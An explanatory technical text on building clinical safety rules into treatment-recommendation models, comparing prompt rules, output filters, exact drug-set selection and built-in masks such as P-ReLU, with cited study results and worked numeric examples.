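Tao and colleagues tested how much the rules, which they call "guardrails", contribute. Using the MIMIC-III records of about 21,000 patients with sepsis, they estimated from past treatment how well patients would do under Delphi's policy. The main estimate was 1.47 with the rules and 0.91 without them, where higher is better. A second method, doubly robust estimation, gave 1.29 with the rules and 0.71 without. But when they repeated the main estimate on 100 resampled versions of the data, the average was slightly higher without the rules, at 0.80 against 0.78. This makes the benefit of the rules less certain.

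Eight intensive-care physicians also rated treatment decisions for 50 patients without knowing whether they came from Delphi or from the original doctors. On a seven-point scale for safety, Delphi averaged 5.01 and the doctors 4.54. The physicians would have adopted 83.75% of Delphi's recommendations and 78% of the doctors' decisions. These results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they don't measure how often Delphi broke a guideline rule.

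### Rules in a prompt

A clinician can easily add a rule to a language model by writing it in the prompt as plain text, such as "avoid this antibiotic in severe kidney disease". The developer doesn't need to change the model. The rule changes how likely each answer is, but the model can still output any drug name.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, tested this on hospital patients with pneumonia. Their prompt included the patient's admission notes, seven measures of liver and kidney function, the five most similar past cases, relevant passages from treatment guidelines, and physicians' rules. The rules covered which bacteria to treat, which drugs not to combine, and what to do when the liver or kidneys work poorly. Two respiratory physicians decided the correct prescription for each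 patient.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 gave the best results. The table shows its F1 scores on 70 test patients with different parts of the prompt.

| Added to the patient's data | F1 for the choice of drug | F1 for drug and dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Rules only | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Similar cases and guidelines, no rules | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Similar cases, guidelines and rules | 0.81 | 0.75 |

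The rules helped a great deal when the model had no other guidance. They helped less when the prompt already included similar cases and guidelines, raising F1 for the choice of drug from 0.7429 to 0.8110. With only 70 patients, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.67 to 0.81 and 0.74 to 0.88), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

F1 measures agreement with the physicians but doesn't distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones, so physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors. They judged 43 to be safe but not the best choice, and two to be potentially unsafe. In both of those cases, the model hadn't taken enough account of the patient's liver or kidney function, even though the prompt contained the test results and the relevant rules.

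There were only two unsafe cases, but they show that a rule in a prompt is not a hard constraint. A hospital could keep the prompt and add a filter. Zhang and colleagues' system already outputs drugs and doses as structured data, so a short program could check each drug against the patient's test results before a clinician sees the recommendation.

### Filtering the options before the model ranks them

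A filter can remove barred treatments before the model chooses among the rest. *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Bee and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for outpatients in Singapore. Rules from clinical guidelines and expert experience select the candidate drugs, and a neural network ranks them by predicted patient outcome.

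The system has separate networks for blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol. The blood sugar network chooses among 13 options, such as making no change, increasing a dose, adding metformin or starting a particular type of insulin. In training, it received a reward if the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was below 7% after three to six months. It received a penalty for episodes of dangerously low blood sugar and the largest penalties for complications or death. It also counted expected rewards from later visits, discounted by 10% per visit.

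Under two of the rules, the system doesn't recommend a higher dose of metformin if the eGFR is below 45, and it recommends stopping the drug if the eGFR is below 30. The network's 13 options don't include stopping metformin, so that recommendation has to come from the rules. A filter that only removes options would prevent the system from adding metformin but wouldn't recommend stopping a current prescription.

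Missing data could still weaken the rules. When a laboratory value was missing, Sun and colleagues used the patient's most recent result from the past year or, if there was none, the median for all patients. If the metformin rules used these filled-in values, they would probably not fire for a patient without a kidney test in the past year.

The data covered 189,520 patients and 6.4 million visits between 2013 and 2018. Sun and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 36,993. Because the system did not guide anyone's treatment, they compared visits where the physician's prescription happened to match what the system would have recommended with visits where the two differed.

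The physician and the system agreed at 43.3% of visits for blood sugar drugs, 51.3% for blood pressure drugs and 58.9% for cholesterol drugs. HbA1c was below 7% three to six months after 61% of the visits where they agreed and 22% of the visits where they did not.

Most of that difference existed before the visit. The average HbA1c was already 6.94% where the system's recommendation matched the physician's choice and 8.08% where it didn't. They matched at 91% of visits where the patient's HbA1c started below 7%, but at only 16% of visits where it started between 7% and 9%, so most matches involved patients who were doing well.

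Sun and colleagues adjusted for HbA1c and about 15 other characteristics, including age, kidney function and how long the patient had had diabetes. Without adjustment, the odds of reaching the target were about 5.8 times as high when physician and system agreed. After adjustment, they were 1.73 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 1.76). The adjusted odds ratios were 1.26 for blood pressure and 1.28 for cholesterol. Episodes of low blood sugar did not clearly differ.

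The narrow intervals reflect the large number of visits and don't account for confounders that the records lack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lack information that influenced the physicians' choices. For example, a physician might avoid a more complicated treatment because the patient has trouble taking the current drugs. The system would have recommended more intensive treatment than physicians did for patients with an HbA1c above 7%, and these records make it hard to know whether those patients would have coped with it.

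The study shows that a rule filter and a neural network can work together on a large, realistic problem. But it compares whole recommendations rather than the system with and without its rules, so it doesn't show that the rules improved patients' outcomes.

### Filtering the finished recommendation

A filter can also act at the end, as in the system that Jiang and colleagues built. One copy of a language model drafts a list of drugs and another criticises it. After up to five rounds, a rule-based step checks the list. If the drug interactions exceed a set limit, it removes the lower-scoring drug from interacting pairs until the list meets the limit. It also removes any drug that triggers a contraindication check, which compares the patient's condition with the proteins the drug acts on.

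On 100 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the system's interaction rate was 1.72%, against 7.64% for SafeDrug on the same stays. The filter explains very little of this difference. When Jiang and colleagues removed it, the rate rose only to 1.81%, which is within the variation between stays, because the language models had already avoided most of the interactions. They also changed the drugs for the patient with an eGFR of 38. The critic flagged metformin and ketorolac, and the first model replaced them with insulin and acetaminophen.

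The main benefit of a filter, though, is that it applies the same check every time, which an average doesn't show. The critic is a language model and may miss a contraindication in the next patient, just as DeepSeek-V3 missed two in the pneumonia study. The filter may rarely block anything, which is a good sign because it means few contraindicated recommendations reach it.

An output filter needs a rule for what happens after it removes a drug. If the model recommends only one drug and the filter removes it, the patient is left without a recommendation. A filter that selects the model's next-best allowed drug avoids this and makes the same choice as a mask inside the network.

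Sometimes the right response is a lower dose. Jiang and colleagues examined the 23 stays in which their system's list differed most from the doctors' list. In eight of them, the critic had flagged kidney or liver damage, and the first model dropped a whole class of drugs when it could have reduced the dose. A filter that can only remove drugs would do the same. If dose matters to the rule, each dose range should be a separate option, so the rule can bar the high dose and leave the low one.

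### Choosing a whole set under an interaction limit

Removing drugs one at a time works less well when the rule concerns combinations, because each removal affects which other drugs can stay. Suppose a model has to choose two of the following drugs without any interaction between them:

| Drug | Score | Interacts with |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | B and C |
| B | 0.8 | A |
| C | 0.7 | A |
| D | 0.3 | None |

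A greedy repair starts with the two highest-scoring drugs, A and B. They interact, so it removes B, which has the lower score. The next candidate, C, also interacts with A, so the repair adds D instead. The final set, A and D, has a total score of 1.2. The best set is B and C, which scores 1.5, but the repair can't reach it because it has already kept A.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much accuracy this costs with real patients. They took the drug scores from an existing model and left them unchanged, so that only the method of selection differed. Let *v*ᵢ be the score of drug *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the drug is in the recommended set and 0 if not. For each pair of drugs with a flagged interaction, *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if both are in the set. The exact method solves this problem for each patient:

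maximise Σ *v*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

subject to:

- Σ *s*ᵢ = *K*
- Σ *q*ᵢⱼ ≤ *L*
- *q*ᵢⱼ ≥ *s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ − 1 for every flagged pair

The first condition fixes the number of drugs at *K*, the number the model would have recommended anyway. Without it, a method could meet the limit by recommending fewer drugs. The second condition allows at most *L* interacting pairs. The third keeps the count correct, because if both drugs are in the set, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so *q*ᵢⱼ can't be 0. A standard solver found the best possible set for every patient.

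Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three ways of repairing the model's original list. The first, greedy repair, works as in the example. The second method first removes the drug with the most interactions in the current list. The third starts from the second method's result and keeps swapping one drug for another as long as the total score improves. The table shows the Jaccard similarity between each method's lists and the drugs doctors prescribed.

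| Method | Loose limit (13.6% of pairs) | Strict limit (8% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 0.4107 | 0.3790 |
| Most interactions first | 0.4155 | 0.3937 |
| Most interactions first, then swaps | 0.4186 | 0.3963 |
| Exact selection | 0.4207 | 0.4027 |

Exact selection performed best at both limits, and its advantage was larger at the strict one. When the limit is loose, many high-scoring sets satisfy it, so an early mistake matters less. At the strict limit, exact selection beat the swapping method by a small but clear margin (0.0064, 95% confidence interval 0.0049 to 0.0078).

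Before any repair, the average list of about 27 drugs contained 15.2 that the doctor had prescribed. At the strict limit, this number fell to 14.7 with exact selection and 14.0 with greedy repair. So a little more than half of the loss under greedy repair was due to the method rather than the limit itself.

The experiment tests only limits on the number of interactions, which take no account of kidney function, allergies, doses or how serious each interaction is. Even the strict limit of 8% allows 28 interactions among the 351 possible pairs in a list of 27 drugs. Those 28 could include sildenafil and nitroglycerin. To exclude that combination, a developer would add a separate condition for the pair.

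Patient-condition rules are simpler to add. If the kidney rule bars metformin, the developer sets *s*(metformin) to 0. When these are the only rules, the developer doesn't need a solver. Replacing the barred drugs with the next-highest-scoring allowed drugs gives the best set of that size, because removing metformin doesn't change which other drugs the patient may take. Exact selection becomes worthwhile when the rules also restrict combinations.

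### Matching the method to the rule

For a contraindication, the choice is between a filter and a built-in constraint, and the reasons for preferring one are mostly practical. A filter works with any model, including one that a hospital has bought and can't change. Staff can read and update the rules without changing the model. But a filter checks only the recommendations that pass through it. If the hospital later connects a second application directly to the model, that application won't have the rules unless someone adds them.

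A built-in constraint is part of the network, so every application that uses the network also gets the rule. The network can also be trained with the rule already in force. But the developer needs access to the network and has to write the rule in a form the network can encode, such as the linear tests of P-ReLU. When a drug's label changes, as metformin's did in 2016, the hospital needs a new version of the model.

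A system can combine these methods. For example, a diabetes model could use a built-in constraint for an eGFR below 30, a penalty for cautions and an output filter for rules that change often.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | None for an individual patient | Tuning, and possibly lower accuracy | Reducing an average, such as the interaction rate |
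| Penalty when the model chooses | Works only if the penalty exceeds the gap between predictions | Clinicians have to agree on its size | Cautions that allow exceptions |
| Weighted vote | None | The rule is weak near its threshold, and training can change its weight | Preferences between acceptable doses |
| Rule in a prompt | None | Easy to write, but every answer needs checking | Language models, together with a filter |
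| Output filter | Covers every recommendation that passes through it | Separate software, and a plan for replacing what it removes | Contraindications in a model that the hospital can't change |
| Exact selection | Covers every limit in the optimisation problem | A solver has to run for each patient | Rules about combinations in long drug lists |
| Built-in constraint | Covers every output of the network | Access to the network, and a new version when the rule changes | Stable contraindications in a model that the developer controls |

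## Building the rule into the network

A built-in constraint changes the network's scores before the network chooses a treatment. P-ReLU scores each treatment by its predicted outcome and recommends the one with the lowest score, so Sun and Tsiourvas enforce a rule by adding a very large number, *M*, to the score of every treatment the rule bars. A few extra neurons determine when to add *M*.

### The network without a rule

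A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A hidden neuron in P-ReLU multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer has one output per treatment and no ReLU, so a prediction can be negative. The full-size warfarin network has five hidden layers of 100 neurons each and three outputs, for the low, medium and high doses.

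All the treatments share the hidden layers, so the records of patients on one treatment also affect the predictions for the others. Sun and Tsiourvas expect this to help when there are many treatments, because fitting a separate model to each leaves fewer records per model.

Their worked example is small enough to calculate by hand. It has two patient features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. The two hidden neurons calculate:

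*h*₁ = max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0)

*h*₂ = max(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5, 0)

The predicted outcomes are:

*y*₀ = −0.5*h*₁ + 2*h*₂

*y*₁ = 0.5*h*₁ − *h*₂

For a patient with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.6, *h*₁ is 0.2 and *h*₂ is 0.9. The predicted outcome is −0.1 + 1.8 = 1.7 under treatment 0 and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 under treatment 1. Lower is better, so the network recommends treatment 1.

### The rule unit

The example's rule is that a patient with *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1 and *x*₂ > 0.5 must get treatment 0, so the barred set contains only treatment 1. For the patient (0.8, 0.6), the rule unit works as follows:

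1. One neuron for each linear test calculates how far the patient is above the threshold. The results are 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
2. The unit takes the smallest result, 0.1. The smallest number is positive only if all of them are, so this step does the work of "and".
3. A step function turns a positive number into 1 and anything else into 0. Here it gives 1, which means that the rule fires.
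4. The unit multiplies this 1 by *M* and adds the product to the output of each barred treatment. With *M* = 1,000, the score for treatment 1 becomes −0.8 + 1,000 = 999.2.

The score for treatment 0 is still 1.7, which is now the lowest, so the network recommends treatment 0. The table compares this patient with one who passes only one of the tests.

| | Patient (0.8, 0.6) | Patient (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
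| Results of the two tests | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.2 and −0.1 |
| Smallest result | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Output of the step function | 1 | 0 |
| Scores before the rule | 1.7 and −0.8 | 1.2 and −0.5 |
| Scores after the rule | 1.7 and 999.2 | 1.2 and −0.5 |
| Recommendation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |

In PyTorch, the whole unit takes a few lines:

```python
A = torch.tensor([[1.0, 1.0], [0.0, 1.0]])   # one row per test
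b = torch.tensor([1.0, 0.5])                 # thresholds
barred = torch.tensor([0.0, 1.0])            # 1 marks a barred treatment
M = 1000.0

def apply_rule(x, scores):                   # one row per patient
    margins = x @ A.T - b
    fires = (margins.min(dim=1).values > 0).float()
    return scores + M * fires[:, None] * barred
```

Training doesn't change *A* or *b*, because the clinicians' rule already determines them. If training could adjust them, it might weaken the rule, as it can in Delphi.

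Training couldn't easily adjust the unit's weights anyway. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes a small change to each weight in the direction that reduces the error. But small changes don't affect a step function's output, except exactly at the threshold, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Sun and Tsiourvas can use a step function only because the unit's weights are constants. The rest of the network trains as usual, with a loss function that a later section explains.

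Each additional rule gets its own unit. If two rules bar the same treatment and both fire, the network adds *M* twice, which does not change the recommendation as long as another treatment is still allowed.

### The guarantee and the size of *M*

The proof that a barred treatment can never win is short. Suppose that every score the network can produce lies between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, and choose *M* greater than *U* − *L*. When a rule fires:

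- the score of a barred treatment is at least *L* + *M*, which is more than *U*
- the score of an allowed treatment is at most *U*

Every allowed treatment therefore has a lower score than every barred one. The network recommends the treatment with the lowest score, so it recommends an allowed treatment whenever at least one exists. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are. A later section covers rules that together bar every treatment.

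The proof also needs the limits *L* and *U*. When the inputs and weights are bounded, Sun and Tsiourvas suggest finding these limits by setting every weight and every input to its largest possible size and calculating the output. Suppose no weight or bias in the small example is larger than 2 in size. Each hidden neuron is then at most 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and each output is at most 12 + 12 + 2 = 26. By the same reasoning, no output is below −26, so any *M* above 52 is safe.

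Using the trained weights gives a tighter limit. In the example, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1.5, so *y*₀ lies between −0.5 and 3 and *y*₁ between −1.5 and 0.5. *M* therefore only has to exceed 3 − (−1.5) = 4.5. Developers have to repeat the calculation after retraining the network.

In a large network, the simple method gives very large numbers. With 40 inputs no larger than 1 and weights no larger than 0.1, the neurons in the first hidden layer can reach 4. Each later layer sums over 100 neurons, which can multiply the limit by 10. After five hidden layers and the output layer, the limit is 400,000 even without biases, and *M* would have to exceed 800,000. Sun and Tsiourvas used 1,000 in their experiments and report no problems. That value is plausibly large enough, because their warfarin outcomes are all 0 or 1 and the predictions should be of a similar size, but they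 haven't proved that it is.

An input outside the expected range can break the guarantee. If someone enters the patient (0.8, 0.6) in the wrong unit, as (800, 600), the rule still fires, but the predicted outcomes become 2,699 for treatment 0 and −1,299.5 for treatment 1. Adding 1,000 to the score of treatment 1 raises it only to −299.5, which is still below 2,699, so the network recommends the barred treatment.

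The developer can prevent this by rejecting or limiting any feature outside its plausible range before it reaches the network. Alternatively, the developer can drop *M* and replace the score of a barred treatment with infinity. Infinity is higher than any finite score, so the rule holds for any weights that produce finite scores. Setting *M* to infinity in the function above would fail, because computers treat zero times infinity as undefined, which would make the scores unusable for every patient to whom the rule doesn't apply.

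Adding *M* to a score has the same form as a penalty, and it fails in the same way if *M* is too small. With *M* = 3, a patient at (1, 1), whose predictions are 3 and −1.5, still gets the barred treatment because its score, −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, is lower than 3. Once *M* exceeds 4.5, no patient in the permitted range can get the barred treatment, so increasing *M* further changes no recommendation.

In *VAM* (2026), which describes a method for training language models on chess, a training penalty becomes a hard mask only as it approaches infinity. P-ReLU doesn't need that limit because its scores are bounded and it applies *M* when choosing.

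The guarantee covers only the network. A program that rescales the features incorrectly, or matches output 0 to the wrong drug, can still produce a barred recommendation. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists as an open research question when a guarantee for one component extends to the complete system. For a prescribing model, the practical answer is to check the final recommendation that the clinician sees against the rule.

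### Masks for other kinds of output

A mask also blocks treatments in models with other kinds of output. It has to give the barred treatment the worst possible score, which is either the lowest or the highest depending on how the model chooses.

| Output | How the model chooses | What the mask does to a barred treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm, as in P-ReLU | Lowest score | Adds *M*, or replaces the score with infinity |
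| Expected reward, as in reinforcement learning | Highest score | Replaces the score with minus infinity |
| Raw scores that go through a softmax | Highest probability | Replaces the raw score with minus infinity before the softmax |
| A separate probability for each drug | Every drug above a cutoff | Sets the probability to 0 |

The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a probability of exactly 0, because exp(−∞) = 0, and the remaining probabilities still add up to 1. In the earlier example of an injured spleen, the network gave 0.6 to observation, 0.3 to blocking the bleeding vessel and 0.1 to removing the spleen. If a rule bars observation, the other two become 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the ratio between them stays at three to one. The rise from 0.3 to 0.75 isn't stronger evidence for blocking the vessel, since it happened only because the rule excluded observation.

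This kind of mask is common in reinforcement learning. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), for instance, describes it as a standard way to exclude invalid actions in factory job scheduling. Developers often use a large negative number instead of minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use −100,000,000. In their example, four options with equal scores each have a probability of 0.25. Masking one reduces its probability to virtually 0 and raises the others to 0.33 each.

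Huang and Ontañón also tested removing the mask after training. They trained a program to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, with a mask that prevented it from selecting invalid units. The trained program scored an average of 40 on all four map sizes with the mask, but between 17 and 34 without it. On the largest map, the program without the mask selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

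The network hadn't learned the restriction because training doesn't correct an option's score while that option is masked. The score can therefore remain high. A hospital that copied such a network's learned weights into another program would lose the rule unless it also copied the mask.

The mask is simpler for a model that gives each drug a separate probability. If the model recommends every drug above 0.5 and gives metformin 0.8 and insulin 0.6, it recommends both. A rule that bars metformin sets its probability to 0, which leaves only insulin. Unlike in a softmax, the other probabilities don't change, so no other drug takes metformin's place. The developer has to add a step that selects a replacement when the patient needs one.

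If the model can propose both drugs at once, a rule against a combination such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin still needs joint selection.

### When a mask and an output filter agree

A mask inside the network and a filter after it often give the same recommendation. Suppose the model chooses one treatment, and the filter replaces a barred choice with the next-best allowed one. If the mask and the filter use the same trained scores, both recommend the allowed treatment with the best score. In the two-feature example, where the scores are 1.7 and −0.8, a filter would replace treatment 1 with treatment 0, which the mask also recommends.

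The filter and the mask can give different results if the developer trains one network with the rule and the other without it. The network uses the same hidden layers for every treatment, so changing how it learns about a barred treatment can also change its scores for allowed ones.

The same problem arises in a less obvious way when a model plans several treatments in a row. A drug may have a high score today because the score includes the expected benefit of giving another drug next week. If a rule bars the second drug, that score is too high. A filter would block the second drug, but by then the patient would already have had the first. If the model is trained with the rule in force, its score for the first drug takes the restriction into account.

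A filter that only removes drugs from the finished list, such as the final step in the system of Jiang and colleagues, can also give a different result from a mask applied before the models generate the list. With the mask, the models could recommend another drug in place of the excluded one.

Rules about combinations are another exception, because greedy repair and exact selection can choose different sets from the same scores. One reason is that greedy repair uses only the order of the scores, while exact selection adds them up and so depends on how far apart they are.

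The earlier example with four drugs shows the effect. A interacts with B and C, and the model has to choose two drugs that don't interact:

| Scores of A, B, C and D | Greedy repair | Exact selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | A and D | B and C (total 1.5) |
| 10, 1, 0.9, 0.8 | A and D | A and D (total 10.8) |

The order of the drugs is the same in both rows, but exact selection keeps A only when its score is far above the rest. A developer therefore has to decide whether to add up raw scores or probabilities, a choice that makes no difference when the model picks a single treatment. Agarwal and colleagues tried raw scores, probabilities and ranks, each at three interaction limits. Exact selection matched the doctors' prescriptions better than the strongest repair method in all nine combinations, so its advantage didn't depend on any one scale.

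### Reading the network as a decision tree

Sun and Tsiourvas prove that every P-ReLU network, with or without rules, is equivalent to a decision tree, which reaches a recommendation through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question in the equivalent tree is a linear test, such as "is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ below 0.75?"

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on, when its input is positive, or off. Once it is clear which neurons are on, the network contains only multiplication and addition, so each predicted outcome is a linear function of the features. In the example, when both hidden neurons are on, the outcomes are:

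*y*₀ = 1.5*x*₁ + 2.5*x*₂ − 1

*y*₁ = −0.5*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ + 0.5

Treatment 0 has the lower value when *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ < 0.75. The tree first asks whether the rule fires, then whether each neuron is on, and finally which treatment has the lower prediction. The complete tree for the example has six endings:

| Does the rule fire? | Is *x*₁ > *x*₂? | Is *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5? | Is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ < 0.75? | Recommendation |
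|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | | | | Treatment 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treatment 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Treatment 1 |
| No | Yes | No | | Treatment 0 |
| No | No | Yes | | Treatment 1 |
| No | No | No | | Tie, because both predictions are 0 |

A reader can check the rule from this table, since the only row in which it fires ends in treatment 0. The last row shows that the network scores the treatments equally for patients with low values of both features, so their treatment depends on how the software breaks ties. This would be hard to notice in a list of weights.

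In general, the tree has at most one level for each rule, one for each hidden neuron and one for each pair of treatments. With *C* rules, *N* hidden neurons and *K* treatments, the depth is:

*C* + *N* + *K*(*K* − 1) / 2

For the example, this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The formula counts a rule as one question even if it contains several linear tests. If every question must be a single linear test, the example's rule needs two levels.

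The full-size warfarin network has 500 hidden neurons and three treatments, so its tree could have 503 levels before any rules are added. The theoretical limit on the number of separate regions, each with its own linear formulas, is on the order of 100²⁰⁰. Sun and Tsiourvas counted only about 3,000 in practice, but no clinician would read that many prescribing rules.

To get a readable tree, they trained a network with a single hidden layer of five neurons and allowed each neuron only one input weight, so that each depends on one feature. Without the rule on body mass index, its tree has five endings. With the rule, *M* appears in the tree itself. One of the questions is:

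*M* × (BMI > 30) − 0.76 × (VKORC1 A/A) ≥ −0.16

Here "BMI > 30" is 1 if the patient's body mass index is above 30 and 0 if not, and "VKORC1 A/A" is 1 for patients with a particular variant of a gene that affects the dose and 0 for others. If a patient's BMI is above 30, the left side is at least 999.24, so the answer is yes and the patient gets the medium dose. For other patients, the dose depends on the variant. The left side is 0 for those without it, so they also get the medium dose, and −0.76 for those with it, so the answer is no and they get the low dose.

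With a tree of this size, a clinician can follow each branch for heavy patients and confirm that none ends in a low dose. They can also see which features the network uses for everyone else and question any split that makes no medical sense. The tree doesn't show whether the predictions behind a split are right. If the network isn't limited to one weight per neuron, a split may combine many features in one sum, which is much harder to interpret.

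Before the conversion, Sun and Tsiourvas simplify the tree by removing hidden neurons that stay off for every patient in the training data, because these neurons add questions that never matter for those patients. Applying this step to the rule units might delete a rule for a rare condition that no training patient had, so the developer should exempt those units. The simplified tree can also differ from the original network for a new patient who switches on a deleted neuron, so the hospital should use the same version that the clinicians inspected.

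### Rule neurons that overwrite an output

*ConSequence* (Theodorou, Jain and colleagues, 2023) builds rules into a network that generates synthetic health records, which researchers can use when they can't share real ones. For each visit of an invented patient, the network marks each of more than 1,600 medical codes as present or absent.

Each rule is one neuron with fixed weights. A code that must be present has a weight of 1, a code that must be absent has −1, and all others have 0. The neuron adds up the weights of the patient's codes and fires if the total reaches the number of codes that must be present. In one example, the rule is that a patient has gastrointestinal bleeding if they have had a stomach ulcer and now have black stools, but have no history of colorectal cancer, aren't vomiting blood and don't have swollen veins in the oesophagus. Two codes must be present, so the threshold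 is 2. A patient with the ulcer and the black stools reaches it, but if the patient also has the swollen veins, the total is only 1 and the neuron doesn't fire.

When the neuron fires, it overwrites the network's output for the code. This method needs no *M*, so the developer doesn't have to calculate how large the network's scores can get. A rule can also require a code, which a P-ReLU rule can do only by barring all the alternatives. Rules can refer to earlier visits too, because another part of the system first summarises which codes appeared in them.

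The order of the rules matters more in ConSequence than in P-ReLU. A ConSequence rule can test a code that another rule has changed, so the system has to apply some rules before others. P-ReLU rules test only the patient's recorded features, which the rules don't alter.

Theodorou and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic patients with each of several methods, using one model trained on outpatient insurance claims and another trained on hospital records. The table shows the share of patients whose records satisfied every rule.

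| Method | Outpatient data (71 rules) | Hospital data (95 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| Penalty during training | 90.3% | 65.3% |
| Discarding invalid patients and generating new ones | 100% | 100% |
| ConSequence | 100% | 100% |

The penalty hardly helped, and on the hospital data it made no difference. Discarding invalid patients, which is a form of output filtering, was as reliable as ConSequence's built-in rules, but it slowed generation by more than 37%, while the built-in rules slowed it by less than 13%. This speed advantage matters little for a model that recommends one treatment, because a filter can take the next-best option without running the network again.

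ConSequence also predicted real hospital records about 5% better than the model without rules, as measured by perplexity, a standard score for such predictions. But Theodorou and colleagues extracted the rules from patterns in the data, such as codes that never occur in one age group. Clinicians' rules may conflict with the records, so they may not improve predictions in the same way.

### Rules for a continuous dose

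P-ReLU can handle doses only as a list of ranges. Its medium warfarin dose covers doses between 21 and 49 mg a week, and a rule can bar the whole range or none of it. Some models instead output the dose as a number. If a rule limits one dose, the developer only has to cap the output. With a limit of 20 mg, a predicted dose of 26 mg becomes 20 mg, and a predicted dose of 14 mg doesn't change.

A cap isn't enough when a rule links several outputs, such as a limit on the combined dose of two drugs. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, address this problem with two networks. A task network predicts the best values without regard to most of the limits, and a safe network produces values that always satisfy them. The system blends the two:

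output = (1 − α) × task output + α × safe output

The blend uses the smallest α that satisfies every limit. Suppose two doses may add up to at most 100 mg. The task network outputs 90 and 40 mg, 30 mg over the limit, and the safe network outputs 30 and 20 mg, 50 mg under it. Then α = 30 / (30 + 50) = 0.375, and the blended doses are 67.5 and 32.5 mg, which add up to exactly 100 mg. If the task network's output already satisfies every limit, α is 0 and the output doesn't change.

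In tests on electricity grids and bond portfolios, the method never broke a limit. Its solutions were on average at most 1.3% worse than the best possible ones for the grids and 2.4% worse for the portfolios, and each took less than 3 milliseconds. The tests didn't include drug doses. As with *M* in P-ReLU, the guarantee holds only for inputs within the range that the developer assumed when building the safe network.

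The method also requires that any blend of two acceptable outputs is acceptable, which isn't true of every dosing rule. If a drug must be either stopped or given at 10 mg or more, 0 mg and 10 mg are both acceptable, but a blend of the two could be 5 mg, which is not. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) can handle such rules by moving a prediction to the nearest value that satisfies all the rules that apply. If the acceptable values are 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, a prediction of 4.5 becomes 3.

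DisjunctiveNet satisfied every rule in a simulated cooling system, taking about 29 milliseconds per prediction. It did the same when classifying blood cells, except where the rules contradicted each other. In those cases, it left the prediction unchanged. A prescribing system should withhold the recommendation instead.

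## Training a network that contains rules

The rule unit's weights are fixed, but the rest of the network still has to learn from patient records. Some records may show a patient receiving a treatment that the rule bars, and a single one can disrupt training if the developer doesn't prepare for it.

### The loss function of P-ReLU

Sun and Tsiourvas train P-ReLU to predict recorded outcomes accurately and, at the same time, to recommend treatments with low outcomes. The loss for one patient is:

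loss = μ × (outcome under the recommended treatment) + (1 − μ) × (*y* − *ŷ*)²

- *y* is the recorded outcome, and *ŷ* is the network's prediction for the treatment that the patient received.
- The outcome under the recommended treatment is *y* if the patient received that treatment. Otherwise nobody knows it, and the network's own prediction takes its place.
- μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts.

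Training adds up the loss over all patients and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. Suppose the network predicts a 0.45 chance of error for the low warfarin dose, 0.30 for the medium and 0.60 for the high. The patient received the high dose, which was wrong, so *y* is 1. The network recommends the medium dose, so the first part of the loss is 0.30. The squared error for the high dose is (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16. Sun and Tsiourvas set μ to 0.0001 in their main experiments, which makes the loss 0.0001 × 0.30 + 0.9999 × 0.16 ≈ 0.16, almost all of it from the prediction error.

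μ should be small because the network can reduce the first part of the loss just by predicting a better outcome for a treatment the patient never took. If μ were 1, training on the records would never correct such a prediction, and the predicted value could fall without limit.

### What one rule-breaking record can do

In an earlier example, the prediction for a patient with a body mass index of 33 was 0.20 for the low dose, which the rule bars. If the patient received that dose anyway and it was correct, *y* is 0. With *M* = 1,000, the network's output for the low dose is 1,000.20. If the loss uses that output as the prediction, the squared error is about 1,000,400.

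This one record would add more than 200 times as much to the squared error as the other 4,415 patients in the data combined, because an ordinary warfarin record adds at most 1 as long as the predictions stay between 0 and 1.

It would also teach the network to undo the rule. Training can't change *M*, so it can reduce the error only by lowering the network's own prediction for the low dose towards −1,000, where adding *M* brings it back to 0. If training got that far, the difference between scores could exceed *M*, and the barred dose could have the lowest score again.

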